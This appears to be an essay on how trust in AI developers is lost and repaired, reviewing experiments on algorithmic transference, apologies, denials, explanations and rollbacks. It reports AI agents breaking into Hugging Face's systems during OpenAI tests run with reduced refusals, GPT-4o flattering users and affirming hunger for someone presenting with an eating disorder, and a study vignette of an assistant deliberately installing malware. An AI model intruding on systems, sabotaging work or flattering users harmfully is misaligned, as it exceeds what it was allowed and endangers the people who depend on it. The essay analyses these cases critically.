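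Every participant in these studies read about a failure, so some of the gap could reflect how unreliable people already thought algorithms were. In several studies, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations are inaccurate, but this figure did not distinguish between algorithms and people. The result about different contractors is better evidence for their explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted even when participants knew the contractors were different.

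Manoli and colleagues made the missing comparison between chatbots and humans in two experiments about morality. Participants read about a chatbot or human office assistant that either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant's whole group was to act immorally. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the sabotage raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly.

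In the second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs or humans "in general". Sabotage by an AI raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, while sabotage by a human hardly changed the rating of humans (4.05 to 4.15). Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It may be a mild one, since everybody has known hundreds of people, and one more bad colleague is little evidence about humans in general. When two kinds of assistant were compared, people generalised about equally from both.

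### A forgiven firm and a distrusted technology

People can excuse a firm for an algorithm's mistake and still become warier of algorithms. A customer of the investment company might excuse it because nobody there meant to lose her money, yet conclude that such programs are unreliable, which hurts every firm that uses a similar one. People may make both judgments because they see the algorithm as a mindless thing, with no intentions to condemn and no character to distinguish it from other algorithms. This is only an interpretation, because neither Srinivasan and Abi nor Longoni and colleagues measured both judgments in the same people.

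Distrust of a technology can also affect organisations that have not failed. Longoni and colleagues told 200 people that either an algorithm or a person monitoring child abuse for police in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had made a mistake. They then asked how much participants would trust police in Rhode Island who used the same kind of monitor. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 when the monitor was an algorithm and 4.02 when it was a person.

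Distrust seems to spread less easily from one company to another than from one algorithm to another. In another of their studies, 299 people read about wrong benefit calculations by an algorithm, a person or a brand, and rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The average ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Participants assumed that humans had made the brand's decisions, so they may have seen its failure as particular to that company.

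Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that a crisis at one firm spills over to another only if people readily connect the two firms and take the failure as a symptom of a wider problem. People may connect firms that share an industry or country, or that both advertise themselves as driven by AI. Their examples include *Sports Illustrated*, which faced a backlash in 2023 for publishing AI-generated articles under fake authors' names. Other media companies that used AI, such as BuzzFeed, then came under scrutiny.

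Cases like this can't show how much scrutiny the other firms would have faced anyway. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an industry-wide investigation of leading AI developers in autumn 2026, which raises the same problem. Scrutiny of one company could have spread to the others, or the agency could have had separate grounds for examining each one.

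If spillover is substantial, it weakens each developer's incentive to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five developers and a serious failure costs the one responsible $10 million in lost business and each of the others $3 million. The failure costs the industry $22 million, but the developer that could have prevented it bears less than half of that. It would not spend $15 million to prevent the failure, even though the industry would gain if it did.

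A careful developer can expect to lose more from its rivals' failures than from its own. If its chance of failing this year is 1 per cent and each rival's is 10 per cent, it should expect to lose $100,000 through its own failures and $1.2 million through its rivals'. Halving its own risk would save it only $50,000. Any leniency towards the firm that fails makes the problem worse, because it shrinks that firm's $10 million penalty without necessarily reducing what the others lose.

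Competition could change this calculation, because a careful developer may gain the customers that a careless one loses. The careful developer can also explain how its models differ from the careless one's. In the experiment about contractors, that kind of information removed algorithmic transference, but participants learned it from a neutral description. The same information would sound like advertising if it came from a company trying to keep its customers, and readers who already doubt the industry's honesty might dismiss it.

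### The argument over "rogue" agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform millions of software developers use. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling such agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions, and that investigators who start from the model's behaviour risk making the company's defence for it. They point instead to decisions by OpenAI's staff to let the tests continue after warnings. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of safeguards for which a company can be held to account.

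Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, reports that the chairman similarly holds human operators accountable, not their tools. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that US consumer protection liability extends to what a company's agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not be so broad.

OpenAI's own account, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams, said that "a combination of OpenAI models" had driven the incident. The same sentence disclosed that people at OpenAI had chosen to run the models with "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes", meaning that they were less likely than usual to refuse hacking tasks.

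The best argument for the word "misaligned" is that it describes a real technical fault. Trent (2026), in *Rogue AI isn’t rebellion. It’s obedience*, thinks headlines about rogue AI wrongly suggest a machine with its own agenda. He explains that researchers mean a system that pursues the goal people set for it in a way they did not intend, as if a navigation system that only minimised travel time sent a driver through a park. Engineers need to understand such faults because stricter supervision alone would not change how the model pursues its goals.

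This explanation is compatible with what Nguyen and colleagues say about management. A plane can crash both because of metal fatigue and because the airline skipped the inspection that would have revealed it. The disagreement is mostly about which of the two causes people will settle on, and the experiments provide some evidence on that.

Srinivasan and Abi's findings partly support the fear that blaming a model protects the company. Blaming a plain algorithm did, but the effect vanished when the algorithm seemed more human. Calling a model "rogue" suggests it has a will of its own, so the word may protect a company less than "software fault" would. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". The public might not let them, judging by these results and by the participants who kept holding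 developers responsible for an AI system's actions.

Nguyen and colleagues are more concerned with investigators, though, and the experiments have little bearing on that part of their argument. Participants who judged a developer for skipping tests knew about the skipped tests because they were in the story. An investigator has to discover such things, and may not ask for the minutes of a meeting if everyone is discussing the model's behaviour. Opinion research also cannot establish whether misalignment caused the Hugging Face breach, because that depends on technical evidence.

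The choice of words may also affect other developers. Longoni and colleagues' results suggest that people generalise more from a failure they attribute to an algorithm than from one they attribute to a company's staff. Calling the agents misaligned could therefore spread distrust to OpenAI's competitors, while describing the decisions of OpenAI's managers might limit that spread. But if the fault came from training methods that several developers use, people would have good reason to be wary of all their models.

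## What apologies and denials do to trust

Someone who apologises accepts responsibility, which should lower trust because it confirms that the accusation is true. But they also express regret, which should raise trust because it signals that they mean to avoid the fault in future. A denial may persuade people that nothing wrong happened, but it gives anyone who still has doubts no sign that the accused party will change.

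Kim and colleagues used these two effects to explain why earlier experiments had disagreed. In some, victims of harm thought better of a culprit who apologised, while in others, politicians accused of bribery or sexual misconduct made a better impression by denying it.

Kim and colleagues argued that whether an apology does trust more good than harm depends on the type of violation. People infer much less from one failure of skill than from one act of dishonesty, so admitting incompetence does little damage to trust, and the prospect of improvement outweighs it. Admitting a deception does a great deal of damage, and the prospect of future honesty does little to offset it.

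### The job candidate and the tax return

Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 200 business students, who played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a filmed job interview. Near the end, the recruiter told the candidate that people at her previous firm had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains.

The film had four versions. The alleged reason was either that she did not know the tax rules well enough or that she had understated the gains on purpose. She then either accepted responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or she denied responsibility and blamed office politics. The recruiter had only hearsay, so the students could not tell whether the accusation was true. They rated the candidate from 1 to 7.

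| Accusation | Response | Competence | Integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Incompetence | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

As predicted, apologising worked better against the accusation of incompetence, and denying worked better against the accusation of dishonesty. The same pattern appeared in how much responsibility the students would give her, but not in a more general measure of their willingness to take risks with her.

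The candidate's choice of response barely changed how competent she seemed, even when competence was the issue. Admitting that she had not known the tax rules made her seem more honest, and perceived integrity statistically accounted for the effect on hiring. An AI developer that apologises for a botched release may similarly seem more honest without seeming any better at testing its models.

Kim and colleagues estimated how much trust the candidate had regained by having another 71 students rate her just before and just after the accusation, without hearing her response. Their willingness to hire her fell from 5.28 to 3.26 when the accusation concerned incompetence, and from 4.84 to 2.00 when it concerned dishonesty. The apology and the denial therefore both seem to have repaired much of the damage, but usually not all of it. The apology for dishonesty did least for her perceived integrity,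 which had fallen from 5.11 to 2.14 and recovered only to 2.73.

The apology also included a promise, and the denial included an assurance that the new firm need not worry. The experiment therefore can't show how an apology without a promise would have affected trust.

### When the truth comes out later

In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read a memo about a state accountancy board investigation that had found the candidate either guilty or innocent.

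| Accusation | Response | Integrity if guilty | Hiring if guilty | Integrity if innocent | Hiring if innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Apology | 4.60 | 4.21 | 5.34 | 5.20 |
| Incompetence | Denial | 2.62 | 2.85 | 5.07 | 5.31 |
| Dishonesty | Apology | 2.63 | 4.07 | 3.39 | 4.38 |
| Dishonesty | Denial | 2.72 | 2.82 | 5.30 | 5.67 |

A candidate who falsely denied being incompetent scored 2.62 for integrity, almost the same as one who confessed to deliberately filing a false return. Her lie turned a forgivable error into a breach of integrity. An AI developer that denies an ordinary bug takes the same risk.

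A false denial of dishonesty made the candidate much less likely to be hired than a confession did, but it didn't make her seem less honest, presumably because her reputation for honesty was already low. Kim and colleagues found virtually no penalty for this lie on most of their measures. They considered the lack of a penalty irrational and suggested that managers should do more to reward people who admit wrongdoing.

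Apologising was also risky for innocent candidates. After being cleared of dishonesty, a candidate who had apologised scored 3.39 for integrity, compared with 5.30 for one who had denied it. A developer that apologises before it knows what happened could lose trust over something it did not do.

Combining the two experiments gives a rough idea of how tempting a false denial is. Suppose a guilty candidate facing an accusation of dishonesty cares only about being hired, and that the truth will come out with probability *p*. The expected hiring ratings are:

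- Denial: 4.45(1 − *p*) + 2.82*p*
- Apology: 3.57(1 − *p*) + 4.07*p*

These are equal when *p* is about 0.41, so a denial is the better choice if she thinks the chance of exposure is lower than that. If the accusation is incompetence, an apology gets the better rating whether or not the truth comes out. The exact threshold means little, because the figures come from different groups of students. But the calculation suggests that leaks, court cases and outside investigations make honesty more attractive to a developer by raising the chance of a lie being exposed.

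### Declining to comment

Lawyers often advise clients to say nothing. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) tested reticence, a response in which the accused party says it will neither confirm nor deny the accusation. They expected it to do badly because, according to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory, people believe a claim as soon as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if they have the motivation and opportunity. Someone who declines to comment gives people no reason to reject the accusation.

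In the first experiment, 102 graduate students saw the job interview, with a third response in which the candidate said that the details should stay confidential. In the second, 241 undergraduates in Singapore saw television reports about a chief executive who asked employees to accept pay cuts averaging 10 per cent and promised to give up a similar share of his own pay. They then read a newspaper article in which insiders alleged that he had received the money after all. The two versions differed in whether he had known all along that the company could not cancel the payment.

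Declining to comment on an accusation of incompetence was clearly worse than apologising. The chief executive scored 3.60 for integrity when he declined to comment and 4.70 when he apologised. The results for accusations of dishonesty were less consistent. The job candidate seemed less honest when she declined to comment (3.57) than when she denied the accusation (4.41), but more honest than when she apologised (2.22). The chief executive's score when he declined to comment (2.49) did not differ significantly from his score when he denied the accusation (2.81).

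So reticence was never clearly the best response, but it was not always the worst. It did badly even though many participants considered it fairly legitimate, giving the chief executive's refusal a median score of 4.33 out of 7 for legitimacy and appropriateness. A real company may stay completely silent in the hope that most people never hear the accusation. The experiments can't show how often that works, because every participant had heard it.

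### A company that denied bribery

*Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) tested whether the findings about individuals also apply to companies. At Lund University in Sweden, 282 students read two newspaper articles about Renergi, an invented Swedish energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, investigations were still under way and the alleged recipients denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, hidden-camera footage showed an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. The company then either admitted the bribery and apologised, or strongly denied it and called the allegations "groundless".

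When the evidence was weak, denial did better than apology on every measure, as Fuoli and colleagues expected. They expected apology to do better when the evidence was strong, but it did not. In that case, Renergi scored 3.16 out of 7 for integrity after denying the bribery and 2.43 after apologising. Denial also had a small advantage for benevolence, and the two responses did equally well for perceived ability and "trusting intentions".

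This seems to contradict the experiment with the accountancy board, in which the guilty generally did better if they had apologised. Differences in design could explain much of the conflict:

- The board's ruling was conclusive, but the video footage was not. Students who saw the strong-evidence version gave the evidence an average strength of only 4.84 out of 7.
- The job candidate's denial came first and the ruling later proved it false. Renergi's denial came after the footage, and nothing later in the story proved it false.
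- Renergi gave no arguments for its innocence, so readers had nothing specific to pick apart.
- Most participants were Swedish. Fuoli and colleagues suggest that people who trust their courts may assume that a guilty company would not risk such a lie.

The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues' overall result combines both types of accusation, and much of the advantage of apologising came from the accusation of incompetence. When the board confirmed that the candidate had been dishonest, having apologised did not improve her perceived integrity in that experiment either. The studies disagree mainly about what people would then do, which they measured with very different questions. Kim and colleagues asked students whether they would hire the candidate, while Fuoli and colleagues asked whether the authorities should keep an eye on Renergi, whether it needed stricter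 controls and whether it should operate without direct supervision.

Those questions are close to the ones that matter for AI regulation. The four groups' averages ranged from 2.42 to 3.14, below the midpoint of 4 on a scale where a higher score means less desire for supervision. A denial could therefore make a company look more honest without persuading people to leave it unsupervised.

Fuoli and colleagues did not measure trust before the company responded, so their results show which response left trust higher, but not whether either repaired it. The response, the evidence and participants' general distrust of corporations together explained at most 15 per cent of the variation in any rating.

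The results of many earlier experiments on corporate crises had favoured apologies. Fuoli and colleagues point out that most of these experiments concerned accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people probably see as failures of competence. Some also combined the apology with other measures, such as an offer to pay victims' medical bills.

### Apologies for failures by machines

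In *I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019), 82 people played a ten-round shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. In some rounds, a player could either collect extra points or freeze the opponent for 15 seconds. Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but broke that promise in the third round. It then either said it had hit the wrong button or exclaimed, "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied pushing the button.

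In the next round, participants could take revenge by freezing Echo, but this earned an average of 58 points, compared with 90 for the alternative.

| Echo's reaction | Echo's later response | Participants who froze Echo |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 14% |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 29% |
| Celebration | Apology | 30% |
| Celebration | Denial | 60% |

Overall, denial raised the rate of retaliation from 22 to 44 per cent. After the celebration, participants retaliated most when Echo denied what it had done, although Kim and colleagues' theory would favour a denial in that case. But these participants had just watched it happen, whereas the students in the hiring experiments had heard only an unproven accusation. Viewers in Zhang's experiment also saw less integrity in the healthcare robot when it denied fault for a mistake they had seen.

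When participants rated their trust in Echo after the game, the results looked more like those for people. If Echo had blamed the wrong button, participants rated it 3.54 out of 7 when it apologized and 2.73 when it denied fault. If it had celebrated, denial led to slightly higher trust than apology, but the difference was not significant. Sebo and colleagues suggest that the retaliation expressed immediate anger, while the ratings came from calmer reflection.

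Participants also agreed more strongly that Echo had lied when it celebrated and then apologised (6.50 out of 7) than when it celebrated and then denied everything (5.05), even though the denial added a second lie to the broken promise. In the apology, Echo removed any doubt about the broken promise by saying, "I promised I wouldn't, and I did".

In *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, published in *AI & Society*, participants received estimates from an AI or human adviser that then made an obvious mistake. Some of the AI's apologies attributed the mistake to its own limitations, and others to the information people had fed into it. Apologies that blamed the information did more to restore reliance on the AI when the task was estimating weights, but not when it was judging attractiveness.

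A developer can't easily use this tactic, because it usually chooses the training data. Even when the cause of a failure lies outside the model, the company may be responsible for it, so an apology that protects the model's reputation could damage the developer's.

Some evidence does favor accepting blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), 37 participants preferred artificial agents that sincerely accepted blame to those that shifted it. The paper also describes earlier findings that accepting blame suits autonomous, humanlike machines, while blaming outside factors can help more machine-like ones. Chatbots converse fluently and increasingly act on their own, so they may belong with the humanlike machines. But the sample was small, and *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) still describes research on the subject as an emerging field.

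PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis* reports on work by Sera Choi, a doctoral student. Participants saw a fictional company, whose AI recruiting tool favoured men, deny the problem, make an excuse or apologise. In an experiment with 532 people, probably part of the same project, an apology helped the company's reputation more than a denial or an excuse. All three responses worked better when the company strongly expressed care for people.

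This fits Kim and colleagues' theory if participants saw the bias as an oversight, but it doesn't show that they did. The experiment also measured reputation and relations with the public, which are not quite the same as willingness to be vulnerable to the company.

### Who should apologise

A developer can apologise through its chief executive, an unnamed company account or the model itself. The experiments above tested these speakers separately, in different stories. The table compares integrity ratings, out of 7, for people and companies accused of dishonesty without conclusive proof.

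| Who responded | Experiment | Apology | Denial | Advantage of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | Kim and colleagues | 2.73 | 4.39 | 1.66 |
| Job candidate | Ferrin and colleagues | 2.22 | 4.41 | 2.19 |
| Company, weak evidence | Fuoli and colleagues | 2.44 | 3.59 | 1.15 |
| Company, strong evidence | Fuoli and colleagues | 2.43 | 3.16 | 0.73 |
| Chief executive | Ferrin and colleagues | 2.27 | 2.81 | 0.54 |

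The job candidate, the company and the chief executive all received similarly low ratings after apologising for dishonesty. Denial helped the candidate, who was unknown, much more than it helped the other two. People may give a stranger the benefit of the doubt more readily than a powerful person or a business, but the accusations, evidence and participants also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. The chief executive was answering for his own conduct, whereas the head of an AI company who apologises for a model is mostly taking responsibility for other people's work, which might make the apology seem more generous or less sincere.

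Researchers at the University of Kansas compared human and AI authors more directly. They invented a chocolate company whose products had reportedly made customers ill, as PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses* explains. Participants read a statement that they believed either a person or an AI system had written. According to the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content*, people favoured statements they believed a person had written, and it made no difference whether the statement apologised, expressed sympathy or simply gave information.

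A developer would therefore probably do better to put a person's name on its apology than to let its chatbot write it. The evidence is indirect, though, because it concerns a chocolate company. Customers of an AI company might find an AI-written statement more natural, or might resent it more if AI had caused the harm.

Chatbots often apologise to users, and *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) examines whether users prefer those apologies to be rote, empathic or explanatory. *Beyond bullshit* argues that none of them is a real apology, because a chatbot only echoes what people say and is probably not the kind of moral agent that can apologise. The words can still affect people, since players retaliated less when Echo said sorry. But a chatbot's apology doesn't commit the company to anything, and only the company can change how it trains and tests the model.

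### From invented firms to real ones

The people who judged Renergi and the chocolate company had no history with either. But someone who already distrusts OpenAI or Google may take an apology from the company as confirming that distrust, and a denial as another lie. Fuoli and colleagues found some sign that such attitudes matter, since participants who distrusted corporations in general more strongly wanted the authorities to supervise Renergi.

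The researchers also usually told participants what kind of violation had occurred. The article about the chief executive said that his critics and defenders agreed on whether the issue was competence or integrity. After a real AI failure, people often argue about which it was. A developer that apologises for "a mistake" is partly trying to persuade them that nobody made a deliberate choice, and these experiments show little about how often that works.

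Most participants saw one accusation and one response, then gave their ratings within minutes. Apologies and denials may have different effects in longer relationships, but earlier research doesn't agree on how. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which admitting fault restored cooperation better after a short series of interactions, while denial worked better after a long one. Fuoli and colleagues cite a case study of a real organisation in which openness helped in the long run. Effects can fade even within Echo's ten-round game, where participants first retaliated more against the robot that had celebrated, but no longer did so by their second chance to freeze it. A rating given right after an apology is weak evidence about trust a month later, especially if the same company has failed again by then.

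### When restoring trust misleads people

Dishonest companies could exploit these findings. Fuoli and colleagues warn that a guilty company could use denial to escape accountability, particularly in the first days of a crisis, when the public is paying most attention and the company knows far more than anyone else. They insist that companies should never lie to the people who depend on them. Sebo and colleagues have a similar worry about robots that deny responsibility or present a deliberate act as a mistake.

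Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, sets out the argument that apologising robots may cause people to blame the wrong party. If a chatbot gives a sincere-sounding apology for dangerous medical advice, a user may blame the chatbot and never ask whether its developer tested it properly.

A response that restores trust by misleading people is not a success, because it encourages them to take risks they would refuse if they knew the truth. Suppose a developer falsely denies that its chatbot leaks private conversations. Users who believe the denial will keep confiding in the chatbot, so a more convincing denial puts them at greater risk. If the accusation is false, the same denial helps users, since they can keep using a safe product.

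Most trust-repair experiments measure how much a response raises trust, whether or not the accused party deserves that trust. A better measure for users is whether the response brings their trust closer to what the developer deserves. An honest apology can do that even if it lowers trust, because people who learn that a company deceived them have good reason to be more careful with it.

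## What technical explanations and rollbacks add

People who hear an apology may still want to know what went wrong and whether it is still happening. A technical explanation gives them a cause and perhaps some reason to think that the fault is limited. Rolling back the model stops the harm, but the developer also loses any improvements that came with the faulty version.

Neither a technical explanation nor a rollback shows that the next release will be safe. Suppose, for illustration, that each update has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious fault, and that the cause the developer has just found accounts for a fifth of that risk. Eliminating that cause would only reduce the risk to 8 per cent. A rollback would not reduce it at all, because it restores an old model without changing how the developer builds new ones.

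A rollback is weaker evidence that a developer is careful if it follows a public outcry, because almost any company would then withdraw a faulty model to avoid losing customers. For example, an observer might be 80 per cent sure that a developer is careful, and think that careful developers withdraw a faulty model after an outcry with probability 0.95 and careless ones with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, the rollback would raise the observer's confidence only to about 83 per cent. If the developer had withdrawn the model before anyone outside noticed the fault, the probabilities might be 0.4 and 0.05, and the observer's confidence would rise to 97 per cent.

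### Explaining a chatbot's mistakes

For *Who's Sorry Now*, researchers at IBM and the University at Albany showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong, cited an article that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching when Alice asked about careers. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an empathic one acknowledged the effect on Alice, and an explanatory one gave the cause. The chatbot then corrected the mistake in the same way regardless of the apology.

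Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, but not for every mistake. After the wrong reservation time, they clearly preferred an explanation to empathy, and empathy to a rote apology. After the invented article, they had no significant preference. After the career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, and did not significantly prefer the explanation to the rote apology. That explanation attributed the advice to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, and some participants took this as an excuse for sexism.

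Among people who rejected an explanatory apology, 12 per cent objected that it made excuses or shifted blame, and 7 per cent said the explanation made the chatbot less credible. The chatbot explained the invented article by saying that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking those answers. This explanation is accurate, but it gives users good reason to expect more invented articles.

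The experiment measured which apology people liked, which is not the same as trust. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation, but under 5 per cent called it more trustworthy.

Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, measured trust among 357 people who used an online shop's customer service chatbot that either misunderstood them or failed to understand them at all. Some participants then got a humanlike response, either an apology or a question about where the error lay. Others got a technical one, either a "local explanation" of what had influenced that particular answer or a set of alternative options. Trust was higher after the apology, the explanation or the options than after no repair, but the question made no significant difference. Overall, the technical responses did about as well as the humanlike ones.

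TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* summarises a later experiment by the same researchers with 261 people. Both approaches again restored stated trust to a similar degree, but people who received the technical responses were significantly more likely to keep using the chatbot. This may be because a customer who sees a list of alternatives can click on the right one and finish the task without thinking any better of the chatbot.

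A customer can also partly check a local explanation. An example from TU Dortmund gives each item a score, such as 0.78 for "jeans", and the customer knows whether she was asking about jeans. An AI developer's users have nothing of their own to compare with its account of how it trained and tested a model.

Whom an explanation blames also matters. Chen and colleagues had 512 people in China read a conversation in which an AI doctor gave questionable advice about fish oil, then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the patient, for not giving enough detail. Participants trusted it more when it blamed itself. Following up with factual advice restored more trust than sympathy did when the AI had blamed itself, but sympathy worked better when it had blamed the patient. People may be more willing to accept information from a system that has admitted fault, and may need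 reassurance from one that has blamed them.

### Short and long explanations

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared brief explanations with detailed ones. Participants played hospital workers delivering medicines to patients' rooms. For each of 60 deliveries, they could send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. When a robot failed, it gave one of four messages. In a brief explanation, it might say that it had mixed up the room numbers. In a detailed one, it might say that a smudge on its cameras had confused it, that a staff member had cleaned the lens and that the problem would not recur.

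The researchers used a statistical model that treats trust as either high or low and infers it from people's choices. They then estimated how likely trust was to change after each event:

| What happened | High trust stayed high | Low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
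| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

Of the four messages, the long explanation was the most likely to restore trust in people who had lost it, but a single successful delivery was twice as likely to do so. For people who still trusted the robot, a short explanation or a denial worked better. Perhaps the extra detail made them think harder about the failure.

These estimates are rough because they come from only 16 people. Even if all of them had sent the robot every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. The long explanations also described a repair, so they may not have helped because of their length.

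The scoring of the game raises a more serious problem. Participants earned 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 whenever they steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time, so sending it alone earned an average of:

(0.75 × 50) − (0.25 × 100) = 12.5 points

The robot would have had to succeed about 87 per cent of the time to be worth sending. Steering took more effort but scored better, so an explanation that restored someone's trust encouraged them to make the choice that was worse in points. The explanation may have been accurate about the smudged lens, but it left out how often the robot failed, which the participant needed to know.

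### Telling users that the model has changed

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested what happens when users hear that a faulty system has been upgraded. They asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had correctly identified either animals or shapes. Some were familiar, such as cats and circles, so mistakes were easy to spot. Others were obscure animals or made-up shapes, and participants judged the AI's answers to these correctly only about half the time.

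The AI identified eight of the first ten pictures correctly, two of the next ten and eight of the last ten. Before the last ten, it either apologised, denied fault, promised to do better, reported an update to its model or gave no message. The update was fictional, and the AI's accuracy improved equally for everyone.

As the AI made mistakes, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. By the end, people who had heard about an update trusted the AI about 0.7 points more than people who had received no message. The announcement alone therefore raised trust by about as much as the mistakes had lowered it, and left it higher than at the start. People who had received the promise trusted the AI no more than those who had received no message.

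Participants' comments suggest why. Some thought a machine could not sincerely promise anything, or had presumably been doing its best already, while an update sounded like something that had actually happened. Pareek and colleagues add that an update implied that the cause was a flaw in the old model, and so made people less inclined to suspect the AI of deceiving them.

The AI in this experiment was exactly as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the extra trust had no basis in its performance, though participants could reasonably expect an updated model to be better than the old one. A real developer could get the same benefit by announcing an update that fixes very little, especially where users can't judge the answers. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit would last. It also had the AI report its own update, and people may be more suspicious of a company that is selling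 a product.

How much trust there is to repair depends partly on when the failure happens. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 364 people worked with a simulated AI that checked images for threats. Participants played either military operators or social media moderators, and each saw 14 images. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

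Trust was lowest when a serious mistake came at the end, averaging 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when the mistake at the end was minor. The differences between individual groups were statistically significant only in the military scenario, where a serious final mistake left trust 0.85 points lower than no mistake did. In the social media scenario, the same gap was 0.55 points and could have been due to chance.

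People who saw the mistake first then saw 13 correct answers before rating the AI. "It went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool," one of them wrote. A developer that quickly replaces a faulty model with one that works may give its users a similar chance to recover their trust. If the developer switches the product off instead, the failure remains their latest experience of it. Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this effect by arranging a system's results so that good ones come last.

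### OpenAI's rollback of the flattering update

OpenAI did not announce its sycophantic GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. It released the update in late April 2025 and spent the weekend monitoring how people used it. Complaints soon spread. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger.

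By Sunday, OpenAI had accepted that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback also removed some intended improvements, such as better use of the chatbot's memory and more recent data. Users could check for themselves whether the flattery had stopped, whereas they couldn't verify what OpenAI wrote about it. But the rollback couldn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and it came after the outcry had begun, so a less careful company might well have done the same.

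In its first explanation, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, adjust its training, let more users test models before release and offer a choice of personalities. It did not mention any doubts among its staff about the update.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's post about the problem "relatively thin", although he thought it notable that the company had published anything about it. On OpenAI's forum, a user in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained that the company was describing manipulation as a matter of personality, and that there was "no accountability".

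The second explanation was much more detailed. OpenAI said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, but together seemed to have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had not explicitly made it part of the hands-on testing. The update did well in automated tests. Some expert testers were uneasy about it, but OpenAI launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

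The two accounts are compatible, but they can lead readers to different judgments. Someone who read only the first could blame a technical miscalculation, while a reader of the second knew that OpenAI had decided to go ahead despite a warning. In the terms of fairness theory, that reader had learned that the company could have acted differently. They might think less of its care for users but more of its honesty.

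OpenAI probably did better to reveal the testers' doubts itself than to leave them for a journalist to find. If they had leaked, leaving them out of the first post would have looked like concealment. Publishing them also let OpenAI describe them in its own words, as subjective impressions that conflicted with good test results, which makes the launch sound like an understandable misjudgment. Outsiders can't read the testers' original comments, so they can't check whether the comments fit that description or were much more pointed.

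Even the detailed account did not establish the cause. OpenAI called it an early assessment and said each of the changes "may have played a part". If the explanation is right, it is only partly reassuring, because it means changes that pass their tests individually can still do harm together. Ten such changes can form 1,013 combinations of two or more. Knowing that one combination caused flattery doesn't show what the others would do, and OpenAI conceded that its tests would not catch everything.

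OpenAI promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the test data looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

Users can easily tell whether OpenAI announces its updates, but they would find it much harder to tell whether testers' doubts now stop launches, because they rarely hear about models that companies decide not to release.

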